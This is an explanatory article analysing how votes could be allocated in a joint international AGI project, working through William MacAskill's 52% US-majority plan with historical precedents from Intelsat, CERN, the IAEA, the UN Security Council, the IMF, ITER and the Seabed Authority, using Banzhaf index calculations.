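# How should voting power be allocated in a joint international AGI project?

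## What is a joint AGI project, and how did Intelsat divide its votes?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do. In a joint AGI project, several governments would sponsor and oversee an effort to build AGI. No such project exists. Private companies do most of the work toward AGI, and the leading ones are American. Several researchers have proposed that governments build AGI together, partly to keep any one country from controlling it alone. Anyone who proposes this has to explain how the governments would make decisions when they disagree.

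One plan for a joint AGI project is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill proposed in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The plan grew out of Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the researcher Rose Hadshar. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States held most of the votes but needed some allied support on a list of important matters. MacAskill keeps that pattern and gives the United States 52% of the votes. He also adds a condition to the usual definition of AGI, which is that the system must do people's work more cheaply than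 they do.

Members of a joint AGI project would vote on contractors and budgets, but also on matters with no close precedent. One is the "model spec", the written statement of values and rules that developers train an AI system to follow. Forethought gives the example of a rule against the AI being loyal to a single country or person. Members would also decide when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Releasing weights is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, so a government that loses such a vote cannot count on undoing the damage in a later one.

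### Vote share and voting power

A voting rule sets who votes, how many votes each member has, and how many votes a proposal needs to pass (the threshold). *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) also covers devices such as permanent seats and separate chambers, but these mostly adjust one of those three settings. Members may have one vote each, or voting may be weighted, meaning that members have different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to what they pay in or how much they use the service. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a supermajority is any higher threshold, such as two thirds or 85%.

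A member's vote share, the percentage of all votes that it holds, can be a very misleading measure of its influence. In *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, the political scientist Lockwood Payton (2010) describes voting power as the ability of states or blocs to control outcomes. This ability depends on the voting threshold and on everyone else's votes as well as a member's own.

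If a proposal needs a fraction q of all votes to pass, a member holding more than 1 − q of the votes can block any proposal alone, because the other members together hold less than q. That member has a veto, even if the treaty doesn't mention one. At a threshold of two thirds, a veto takes just over a third of the votes; at 85%, it takes just over 15%. A member holding more than q can pass any proposal alone.

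Suppose that three countries, A, B and C, share 100 votes.

| Votes of A, B, C | Needed to pass | Who can pass a proposal | Banzhaf index of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 48, 3 | More than half | Any two members | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 49, 48, 3 | Two thirds | A and B together | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 51, 46, 3 | More than half | A alone | 1, 0, 0 |
| 51, 46, 3 | Two thirds | A and B together | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

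In the first row, C has as much power as B with a sixteenth of the votes, because any two of the three members make a majority. If the threshold rises to two thirds, C has no power, and A and B each gain a veto. If the threshold stays at a simple majority but two votes move from B to A, B has no power despite holding 46% of the votes.

The last column gives the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members with enough votes to pass a proposal, then counts for each member the combinations that would fail if that member left. A member's index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts. In the first row, the passing combinations are AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each member is indispensable in two of them, so each scores two out of six. The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is a crude assumption for governments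 with long-standing allies and rivals. It is therefore better at identifying members with no power than at ranking the rest.

Lockwood Payton argues that voting arithmetic matters even in the many international organisations that rarely hold a formal vote, because governments bargain knowing how a vote would go. A country sure to lose a vote has little to offer in exchange for a concession.

### Intelsat's opening votes

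Intelsat began with an interim agreement, which governments signed in Washington in August 1964. A committee ran the organisation, and each signatory had a "quota", a percentage that set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The agreement put the cost of the system at $200 million, so a country with 10% of the votes owed $20 million. To sit on the committee, a signatory needed a quota of at least 1.5%, either alone or combined with partners.

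The negotiators based the quotas on expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres. Forethought notes that including the domestic calls raised the American share, because it added calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The same study gives the opening American share as 60.1%, but it appears to have transposed two digits, and the correct figure is probably 61.0%. The treaty's annex lists 61.0% in the official British printing, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), and the nineteen listed quotas add up to exactly 100% only with that figure. The error matters because it changes whether the United States could have fallen below half. New members' quotas could total at most 17%, and room for them came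 from cutting existing quotas in proportion, so a founder could lose at most 17% of its original share. The lowest possible American share was therefore 50.6% with an opening share of 61.0%, but would have been 49.9% (60.1 × 0.83) with the study's figure. This also makes the study's opening figure inconsistent with its claim that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. The treaty does not state a minimum, which follows only from the cap on new members' quotas.

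| Signatory | Votes in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European signatories | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

A private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), cast the American votes. Congress had set it up in 1962, and the US government designated it as the American signatory. COMSAT also managed the satellite system for all the members.

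### When the United States needed its allies

The committee had a duty to seek unanimity. If it failed, it decided ordinary matters, such as the approval of a particular ground station or the allotment of satellite capacity, by a simple majority of the votes cast. The United States had 61 votes, so it could pass any such decision alone. The American floor guaranteed this power as well as the veto that Forethought describes. The other members together held 39 votes and had no power over these decisions, as measured by the Banzhaf index.

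A different rule applied to fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite system, the budget, large contracts, launches, charges to users and COMSAT's fee as manager. A proposal on any of these needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5, which came to 73.5 at the start. The United States kept its veto, since all the other members together had only 39 votes, but it could not pass a proposal alone. The annex gives Canada, Australia and Japan a combined 8.5 votes, so even with the support of all three, the United States still needed 4.0 more votes from European signatories.

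Britain, France or West Germany could each fill that gap alone, so Europe could block a proposal only if all three, its largest members, opposed it. Britain had insisted during the negotiations that European countries need not vote as a bloc, according to Forethought's survey.

A second provision limited how long Europe could hold out. If the committee had not settled the choice of the first global system within sixty days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The same reduction applied to budget items, contracts and launches for the early phases of the programme. The threshold was now 69.5, exactly the combined votes of the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, so a proposal could pass even if all of Europe voted against it. The United States and Britain together had 69.4, just short of the threshold. If Europe stood firm, the United States needed all three of its non-European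 partners, so Japan, with 2.0 votes, could block a proposal just as Canada could. The quorum was also set at the largest member's votes plus 8.5, so Europe could not close the committee down by walking out.

These results hold for the opening quotas. As newcomers diluted the founders' votes, the 12.5 stayed fixed, so the United States gradually needed a smaller share of the votes it did not hold. At the start it needed 12.5 of 39, or 32%. With newcomers at their limit, it would have needed 12.5 of about 49, or 25%. Even a small share of votes for newcomers could end Europe's special position. If newcomers from outside Europe hold a fraction n of the votes, members other than the United States and Europe hold 8.5(1 − n) + 100n votes, which reaches 12.5 when n is about 4.4%. Above that level, the United States could in principle pass any of the fourteen matters without a European vote, if every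 other member agreed. Argentina, Chile, India, Nigeria and Pakistan all joined in 1965.

In practice, the committee took most of its decisions unanimously. This could be because the Americans made concessions to keep their partners content, or because the partners saw no point in forcing votes they would lose. The record fits both explanations equally well.

### Why both sides signed

The United States did not need partners to build the satellites. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in 1964, the system's entire estimated cost, and had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. Forethought finds no substantial foreign pressure behind the American decision to share control, and the motives were largely political. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man in space, and President Kennedy wanted a success that would also impress developing countries.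 A network owned by many countries would do this better than one America imposed on the world. Washington also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which was planning its own system that would have served mainly rich countries. Acting alone also had practical limits, because other governments had to build or permit the ground stations, and an international body in which every country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies.

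That last experience helps explain whom the United States chose to negotiate with. American officials expected developing countries to demand equal votes, so they kept the talks out of the United Nations and dealt first with a small group of allies. The Europeans responded by negotiating together. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting in Rome that February, describes a European conference of 22 governments. As a counterweight, the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia, whose votes later added up to 8.5.

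The allies accepted an American majority because their alternatives were poor. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. Inside Intelsat, they got satellite service within a few years and free use of inventions from the project's contracts. They also got a share of the manufacturing work roughly in proportion to their quotas, whenever their firms matched competitors on price and quality. Both sides wanted to move quickly. The first satellite went up in April 1965, eight months after the signing, and the system covered the globe by 1969.

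The Europeans were also promised that the 1964 rules would be temporary. The committee had to report by the start of 1969 on what should replace them, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of that report. All parties would have a chance to help set general policy under the new arrangements. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans were postponing the argument until they were in a stronger position. The Americans understood this and, Forethought reports, tried to make the interim period last. This was easier because the old rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The target date for the new arrangements was January 1970, but the definitive agreements did not take effect until February 1973.

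### The definitive rules of 1973

The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), ended the American majority. A Board of Governors took over the committee's work. Votes were proportional to each signatory's use of the satellites, but no Governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other Governors split any excess equally. The cap applied only to votes, so a country responsible for half of the traffic would pay for about half of the system but cast 40% of the votes. Under the interim rules, a country's share of the votes had equaled its share of the payments.

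The Board could approve proposals on important questions in two ways. The first required at least four Governors who together held two thirds of the votes. A Governor with 40% could block this route alone, because the others would hold less than two thirds. The second required the support of all but three Governors, whatever their vote shares. On a Board of twenty, seventeen Governors could therefore overrule the United States and two allies. The United States now needed three other Governors to be sure of blocking a proposal. To pass one by the first route, it needed at least three others who together held about 27% of the votes.

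The treaty also created an Assembly of Parties, in which each member state had one vote and substantive decisions took two thirds of those present and voting. A third body, the Meeting of Signatories, worked the same way. The treaty gives each signatory one vote there, although Forethought lists the body as using weighted votes. The Assembly was formally the principal organ. It decided on amendments to the treaty and confirmed the appointment of the Director General, but on most other business it could only express views or make recommendations. The Board decided on budgets, contracts and satellite design, and its votes were still weighted by use.

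## How would the 52% plan work, and who could pass or block a decision?

Forethought's 2025 Intelsat study left open how a joint AGI project should weight its votes and which decisions should need a supermajority. MacAskill answers both questions in a January 2026 note, which ends with a draft treaty in plain English, though his voting rules have some faults. He describes the note as work in progress, from a line of research he doesn't currently plan to pursue. He is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, and includes them so that others can find the problems.

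### Who owns the project and who votes

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already has arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill chose because advanced chip production depends on them. He leaves out Taiwan, although it is just as important to chip production, to make China more likely to join.

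Votes follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project, and the founders invest in proportion to the equity they receive.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Other eight founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Buyers of the remaining equity | 23% | Countries only |

A country in good standing is a non-member that does not train AI models using more than 10^27 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) without the project's permission, and does not launch cyberattacks or other aggression against members. These countries would split half of their 10% equally and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals could buy some of it, which would give them a share of the profits but no votes.

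Every country that contributes more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on a board of governors. MacAskill does not say how the eight allies would divide their 15%. An equal split would give each 1.875%, enough for a seat. If shares were proportional to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1% and would have no seat, despite being a founding member.

MacAskill's main reason for an American majority is feasibility. The United States leads in AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is American domination anyway, whether the government or private companies build AGI. *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter edition of the note, states in a footnote the underlying assumption that the project needs the United States, which would not accept less influence than this. A majority holder can also decide quickly.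 The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the collection containing the note, is that an international project can deliver most of its benefits even if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions. MacAskill does not argue separately for 52% over any other figure above half.

### Which decisions need allied support

Ordinary decisions take a simple majority of the votes. The United States has 52% even if every share votes, so it can pass or block any ordinary proposal alone. Major decisions take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision:

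- which company to hire to develop AGI
- constraints on the model spec
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to reject an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- enforcement of the project's agreements
- amendments to the treaty

A separate clause requires a supermajority for the project's "responsible scaling policy", a set of commitments that tie safety measures to how capable the models become.

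The United States would decide everything else, including the budget, which needed some allied votes at Intelsat. Members agree not to train models above the 10^27 limit outside the project without its approval, and the project can change the limit over time. Neither approving such models nor changing the limit is on the list of major decisions, so the United States could use its own votes to let an American company train a frontier model independently. The company would still have to accept oversight to verify that its model could not automate much of AI research. When to start or pause a training run is also an ordinary decision, unless the scaling policy covers it. This gap is surprising, because one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting a single project is the chance to slow down at dangerous moments.

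The power to block a proposal is also more useful on some of the nine matters than on others, because blocking only preserves what happens without a decision. If members cannot agree to deploy a model, it stays undeployed, which suits cautious allies. If they cannot agree on constraints for the model spec, there may be none, since MacAskill does not specify a default. The allies could refuse to approve deployment until the constraints passed, but this would work only if "deployment" included using the model inside the project, for example to do AI research. On enforcement, deadlock favours whoever has broken the rules. The United States can always cause a deadlock, since the other holders have at most 48% of the votes.

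### The arithmetic of major decisions

MacAskill does not work through the voting arithmetic, which depends heavily on which shares carry votes. If countries have bought the entire 23% and countries in good standing can vote, then all shares carry votes. In that case, the United States needs 14.7 percentage points beyond its own 52 to reach two thirds. That is 31% of the votes it does not hold, almost the same as the 32% it needed under Intelsat's opening 12.5-point rule.

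The nine founders would together hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than the two thirds needed to pass a proposal. One ally with an average share could therefore stop them if no other country supported the proposal. But the United States could also reach two thirds without any of its eight allies, by winning votes from countries outside the founding group, which would hold 33%. The allies' combined 15% is too little to block a proposal by vote share. They would need more than 18.3 additional percentage points from other countries.

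The founder count gives the allies much more power. A major decision needs two thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four can block it, even though four allies with equal shares hold only 7.5% of the equity. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could block a decision together, and so could the four countries that MacAskill chose for their role in chip production. The United States needs at least five allies to pass a major decision. If the allies have equal shares, those six founders hold 61.4% of the votes and need another 5.3 percentage points from the remaining allies or other countries.

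The American position is much stronger if some of the equity does not vote.

| Equity that votes | US share of votes | Nine founders' share | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 67.0% | No, 14.7 points short |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | No, 8.9 points short |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

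If companies buy the whole 23%, those shares are not counted, and the United States has 67.5% of the votes if the reserved 10% votes and 77.6% if it does not. The United States would probably also start with one of these percentages on the project's first day, but MacAskill does not say who, if anyone, votes on equity that the project has not yet sold. If nobody does, the United States starts with at least two thirds of the votes and falls below that only if other countries buy enough of the 23%.

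How much equity other countries must buy to bring the United States below two thirds of the vote also depends on whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The 52 American points are exactly two thirds of 78, so the US share falls below two thirds once more than 78 points carry votes. If the reserved equity votes, 77 points carry votes before any are sold, and other countries need to buy just over one point. If it does not, only 67 do, and they need to buy more than 11 points, almost half of the 23 for sale. MacAskill estimates from current trends that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum and gave the reserved equity away, 11 points would cost about $122 billion. Countries would also have to compete with companies for the shares, because the plan sets none of the 23% aside for governments.

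The reserved equity probably carries no votes, which is also the reading that gives the United States the most power, but Forethought gives conflicting signals. The note ties votes to equity and explicitly excludes only holders that are not countries, which suggests that countries in good standing would vote. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive in addition to what countries in good standing get. The rule for board seats also fits badly with votes for these countries. With about 190 countries, each would receive less than 0.03% from the equal half, and even India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive only about 1% in total. None of this equity counts as investment, so it would not earn anyone a governor. At Intelsat, small signatories could combine their quotas to gain a seat, but MacAskill includes no such provision.

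The European Union's position is uncertain too. The draft treaty invites it to join as a member but gives no votes to members that are not countries.

Once the United States can reach two thirds alone, it needs other countries' support only to meet the founder count. It can then pass a major decision with any five of its eight allies, and the votes of all other countries cannot change the outcome. There are 93 combinations of five or more allies. The United States is indispensable in all 93, and each ally is indispensable in 35. The Banzhaf index is therefore 25% for the United States (93 of the 373 cases in which a member is indispensable) and 9.4% for each ally, regardless of its equity. This probably overstates the allies' power, because the United States could approach each government separately with rewards or threats of penalties until it had the support of five.

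### The missing founder count in the draft treaty

The draft treaty's voting clause requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions and omits the founder count. The omission is probably an oversight, because MacAskill introduces the treaty as a more detailed version of his proposal. But without the founder count, the United States could make all nine kinds of major decision alone if it held 67.5% or 77.6% of the votes, and each ally's Banzhaf index would fall from 9.4% to zero.

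Sole control over amendments would be especially dangerous at the start. The United States could use its initial two-thirds share to rewrite the treaty before other countries had bought enough equity to reduce that share. For example, it could make its temporary advantage permanent by stopping further sales to governments or raising its own allocation.

When Forethought posted the note on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the United States could make most decisions against everyone else's wishes, and that Five Eyes could do the same for major decisions because it has 67% of the votes. The reader is right about ordinary decisions, but the 67% belongs to all nine founders. Five Eyes has 59.5% if the allies have equal shares and all equity carries votes, and it has only five of the six founders that the note requires. Under the treaty text, however, the United States could pass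 even major decisions alone if it held two thirds of the votes.

### Shutdown switches and split weights

Voting rights are of little use to the allies if the United States can ignore the result. MacAskill worries that it might seize full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI, so he also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, where electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand, and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

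MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. If so, New Zealand could halt a project in which it might hold less than 1% of the votes. If several founders had to act together, the switches would be closer to the voting rule, but the United States could more easily block their use by pressuring a few governments. In a footnote, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this".

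He credits a milder alternative to the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy them at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. No founder could then stop the whole project. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight allies together could destroy about 22% of the chips. If they owned all the chips outside the United States, they could destroy half. Either loss would be serious during training, but the threat would be a weaker deterrent afterwards, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it.

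The other safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that unlocking the weights would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret, such as an encryption key, into separate shares. Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and six a polynomial of degree five. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, then give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and find the key. Five founders would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key has a curve that passes through their five points.

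Like the founder count, this lock lets any four founders block a request. But it gives the United States no special position, so six of the eight allies could unlock the weights without American consent. The United States might well object, since no major decision can pass without its votes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss AI chips that accept new rules only when enough states have signed them cryptographically, and they expect major states to insist on a blocking share. Without one, a state's rivals could combine to slow down the chips it relies on or force it to share its technology. The project could address this concern by encrypting the weights twice, with one key for the United States and another that any five of the eight allies could reconstruct. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and five allies, the same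 number of allies that the founder count requires for a major decision the United States supports.

Splitting the key does not protect the weights while the model is running, because a conventional computer has to decrypt a model to run it. Whoever controls the machines may therefore be able to copy the weights. The founders also cannot take back a key once someone has reconstructed and copied it. MacAskill proposes the scheme only if it is technically feasible.

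The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe could help because they would enforce rules while a model was running. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and the chips would lock down unless the participating states approved an extension or an update. Allies could then withdraw their consent without needing access to a switch inside an American building. But if every state had to sign, any one of them could threaten to shut down the whole system by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the states cannot agree on new ones.

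Such chips would also have to withstand attack by governments that own them and have plenty of time. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough, and regard physical protection against tampering as a less established science than cryptography. A state that secretly defeated the controls on its own chips might benefit from a veto, since it could block updates to other states' chips.

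The draft treaty includes neither the shutdown switches nor the split weights. It keeps only the division of computing, with half on American soil.

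## What would equal votes, a US veto or a supermajority change?

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could by itself pass ordinary decisions and block major ones. This would be unusual. Treaties typically give each member state one vote (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024, *Voting rights in treaties*). According to Forethought's survey of existing bodies, about 20% of international organisations after the Second World War used weighted voting, 45% used majority voting and 35% required unanimity.

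The survey uses a framework from the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who describe the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining it takes to collect enough votes. Exploitation costs are the losses that a majority can impose on the members it outvotes. A higher threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. Posner and Sykes expect similar countries to choose lower thresholds, because a majority is then less likely to want something that badly hurts the rest. The nine founding members in MacAskill's plan are all rich democracies, which suggests a low threshold. But one of them leads in AI and the others mostly don't, so they have very different amounts to lose.

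### Equal votes at CERN and the IAEA

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote on its Council, which sets the research programme, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. Most decisions need a simple majority, although the Council aims for consensus. Contributions depend on national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the total but has the same single vote as Slovakia. Equal voting was controversial even at CERN, and Forethought notes that outside observers pushed for weighted votes.

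Equal votes do little harm to CERN's large contributors. A government that loses a vote may have to pay for an experiment it didn't want, but CERN publishes its results, so the majority gains no military or economic advantage over it. A joint AGI project would own technology that could give the majority a huge advantage, and it would also have secrets to keep. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues that a "CERN for AGI" would struggle to stop an international staff from leaking code or models, which is not a problem in fundamental physics.

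The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and sets safety standards. Every member has one vote in its General Conference, which needs a two-thirds majority to decide financial questions, approve amendments and suspend members. A 35-seat Board of Governors handles most matters, including judging whether a country has broken its inspection agreement. Each governor has one vote, but 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22.

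Countries with advanced technology therefore get reliable seats instead of extra votes. If all 35 governors vote, the 13 cannot pass anything alone, since a simple majority is 18. Approving the budget and choosing the Director General require a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, so any 12 governors can block either decision. A joint AGI project could similarly reserve board seats for countries that supply chips or computing power, but the United States would still have one vote among many.

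The Board's powers are also limited. It owns no reactors or weapons, and if it finds a country in breach, it can only refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Other bodies with equal votes have similar limits. According to Forethought's survey, powerful states expected to lose votes in the UN General Assembly, so they made sure its resolutions would not be binding. Western governments accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, because it was mostly a negotiating forum and they could easily withdraw.

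The African Development Fund, set up in 1973, is a partial exception, because it did control money. The rich donor countries took half the votes and gave the other half to the African members, who made no separate contributions. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, attributes the donors' acceptance of this split partly to the small sums involved.

A government outvoted in a joint AGI project could not easily dismiss the result. Leaving might not help either. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, so a country that left could not lawfully start its own project.

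Equal votes would also make admission decisions very important. Germany and the Netherlands are the only EU countries among MacAskill's nine founders. If the other 25 joined, EU countries would hold 27 of 34 votes. Some treaties let a regional organisation vote on behalf of its members, as Schouten and colleagues note, so the EU might cast all 27 votes as a bloc. If votes depended on investment instead, new members would gain only the votes they paid for.

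Equal votes would not give states equal influence. Zamora quotes an earlier scholar, McIntyre, on the "invisible weighting" that favours the states with the largest interests under any voting rule. A majority that outvoted the United States would still depend on American companies, engineers and data centres to carry out its decision.

### Vetoes in the Security Council and the IMF

The UN Security Council, which makes binding decisions on war and sanctions, has 15 members with one vote each. A substantive proposal needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. According to Forethought, the powerful countries insisted on the veto, while the small ones insisted on a high threshold so that the permanent members would need votes from several of the ten rotating members.

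On the UN Security Council, the five permanent members need four rotating members to pass a proposal, and any seven rotating members can block one. If one ignores abstentions, the Banzhaf index of voting power is 16.7% for each permanent member and 1.7% for each rotating member. The United States can veto any substantive resolution, but to pass one it needs eight other votes and no veto from Russia or China. Much of the Council's gridlock arises because rivals hold its five vetoes, so a joint AGI project in which only the United States had a veto would probably reach decisions more easily.

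At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, the United States can block some decisions alone, even though the rules give no country an explicit veto. Votes depend mainly on each member's quota, its financial subscription. A formula based on the size of a country's economy, its openness to trade and finance, the variability of its receipts and its currency reserves guides the quotas. About 5% of the votes are "basic votes", which all members share equally. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so the other members can outvote it on anything that needs a simple majority. But changes to quotas and amendments to the founding agreement need 85%, and the United States can block them alone because it is the only country with more than 15%.

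The United States can use this veto to keep it, because quotas determine votes and changing quotas takes 85% of the vote. It can therefore reject any change that would push its share below 15%. Forethought reports that the 85% rule is holding up reform, and that the United States has too many votes and China too few. A joint AGI project with the same kind of amendment rule could keep its initial voting shares long after the balance of technology or money had changed. Intelsat's founders reduced this danger by agreeing at the outset to renegotiate.

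### Mixed rules in ITER and the Seabed Authority

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is a rare case of rival powers building a new technology together. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Votes are weighted by contribution, so the EU has about 45% and the other six have about 9% each. If a simple majority decided, the EU could win with any one partner, and the others could win without it only if all six agreed. The EU's Banzhaf index would be 84%, almost twice its vote share. A member can therefore dominate simple-majority decisions without holding most of the votes if the rest are split among many others.

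The weights matter much less than this suggests, because ITER requires unanimity on many of the most important matters, including the budget, the Director-General, cost sharing, new members, amendments and the adoption of the weighted voting system. The United States, with 9% of the votes, can block a budget proposal just as the EU can with 45%. MacAskill's plan would instead leave the budget to the United States.

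Unanimity protects every member from exploitation, but it also lets any member hold up the others. In a fusion experiment, the main harm from delay is a late reactor. In a joint AGI project, a single member, such as New Zealand, could cut off everyone's funding, and a long dispute might let an outside competitor take the lead. But if the main danger were developing AGI too fast, a veto would be valuable for decisions such as deployment.

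The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Governments agreed on its rules before deep-sea mining was commercially possible, which makes it an interesting precedent for AGI. The Authority's 36-seat Council has four chambers. Three have four members each, drawn from the largest consumers of the relevant minerals, exporters of those minerals, and the largest investors in seabed mining. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth.

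A substantive decision needs two thirds of the Council, and no chamber may have a majority against it. If all 36 members vote, 13 can block a decision, but so can three from the same four-member chamber. The chambers therefore protect groups with a common interest without giving any one country a veto. Decisions on how to distribute the financial benefits need consensus.

The United States has never joined the Authority, and its objections went beyond the lack of weighted voting, which Forethought's survey gives as the reason. When President Reagan rejected the original treaty in 1982, he objected that the United States would have too little influence over the Authority's decisions. He also objected to limits on production, compulsory transfers of mining technology, and amendments that could bind the United States without its consent. A 1994 agreement dealt with many of these complaints,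 introducing the chambers and reserving a Council seat for the world's largest economy. The Clinton administration signed it, but the Senate has never approved it.

The voting rules therefore contributed to the original refusal, but negotiators found a compromise that an American administration would sign without weighted votes. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a joint AGI project without an American majority. However, the United States could stay out without losing much. In 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed without going through the Authority. The United States has an even better alternative to cooperation in AI, where it already leads.

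### Four rules for the same nine founders

To compare these rules for the same set of countries, the table below assumes that only MacAskill's nine founding members vote. In the last two rows, the United States has 40% of the votes, the cap that Intelsat adopted in 1973, and each ally has 7.5%. The double majority in the last row requires more than half of the votes and more than half of the founders.

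| Rule | Allies the US needs to pass a proposal | Can allies pass one without the US? | Banzhaf index of the US, each ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | Four | Yes, any five | 11.1%, 11.1% |
| Equal votes, simple majority, US veto | Four | No | 36.8%, 7.9% |
| 40% US share, two-thirds threshold | Four | No | 36.8%, 7.9% |
| 40% US share, double majority | Four | Yes, any seven | 31.4%, 8.6% |

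Under every rule, the United States needs four allies to pass a proposal, and any five allies can block it. The rules differ only in whether the allies can pass one over US objections. That takes five allies with equal votes and no veto, takes seven with the double majority, and is impossible under the other two rules.

The second and third rules are equivalent because the same combinations of countries can pass a proposal under each. Negotiators could therefore give the United States a veto either openly or through a 40% vote share, whichever was easier to defend at home. If the American share in the double majority rose from 40% to 52%, that rule would also become equivalent to the other two, because the eight allies could no longer reach half of the votes.

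This equivalence depends on the allies having equal shares. If they divided their 60% in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany, Japan and Britain could give the United States the two thirds it needs, while the other five allies together could not. An explicit veto with equal votes would avoid this shift of power toward the larger allies.

If major decisions require two thirds of the votes, any share above one third gives the United States a veto over them. The next table shows what a larger share would add, assuming that ordinary decisions require more than half of the votes and founders are not counted separately. The last column assumes that newcomers' votes reduce all existing shares proportionally.

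| US share | Can the US block an ordinary decision alone? | Can it pass one alone? | Share of other members' votes it needs for a major decision | Votes newcomers can hold before the US loses its veto on major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | No | No | 49% | 2% |
| 40% | No | No | 44% | 17% |
| 50% | Yes | No | 33% | 33% |
| 52% | Yes | Yes | 31% | 36% |

Raising the US share of votes from 34% to 52% would give the United States no extra protection from being outvoted on major decisions, because 34% is already enough to block them. The main gain would be the power to pass ordinary decisions alone. The United States would also need less support from other members to pass its own major proposals, and its veto would survive the admission of more members. At 34%, new members could dilute the US share enough to end its veto, although a treaty could prevent this by limiting newcomers'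 votes or writing the veto into the rules.

If the United States held exactly 50% of the votes, nobody could outvote it, but it would need at least one other country's support to pass even an ordinary decision. MacAskill's plan gives it two more percentage points, which removes that need. The extra points would save little time if the United States had even one dependable partner.

A project could also keep weighted votes without giving any member a veto. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. But it takes at least four states to block a proposal, so the three largest cannot do it alone. If a joint AGI project required at least three members to block a major decision, the United States would need two allies to do so, even if it held 40% of the votes.

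### Rules in other AI proposals

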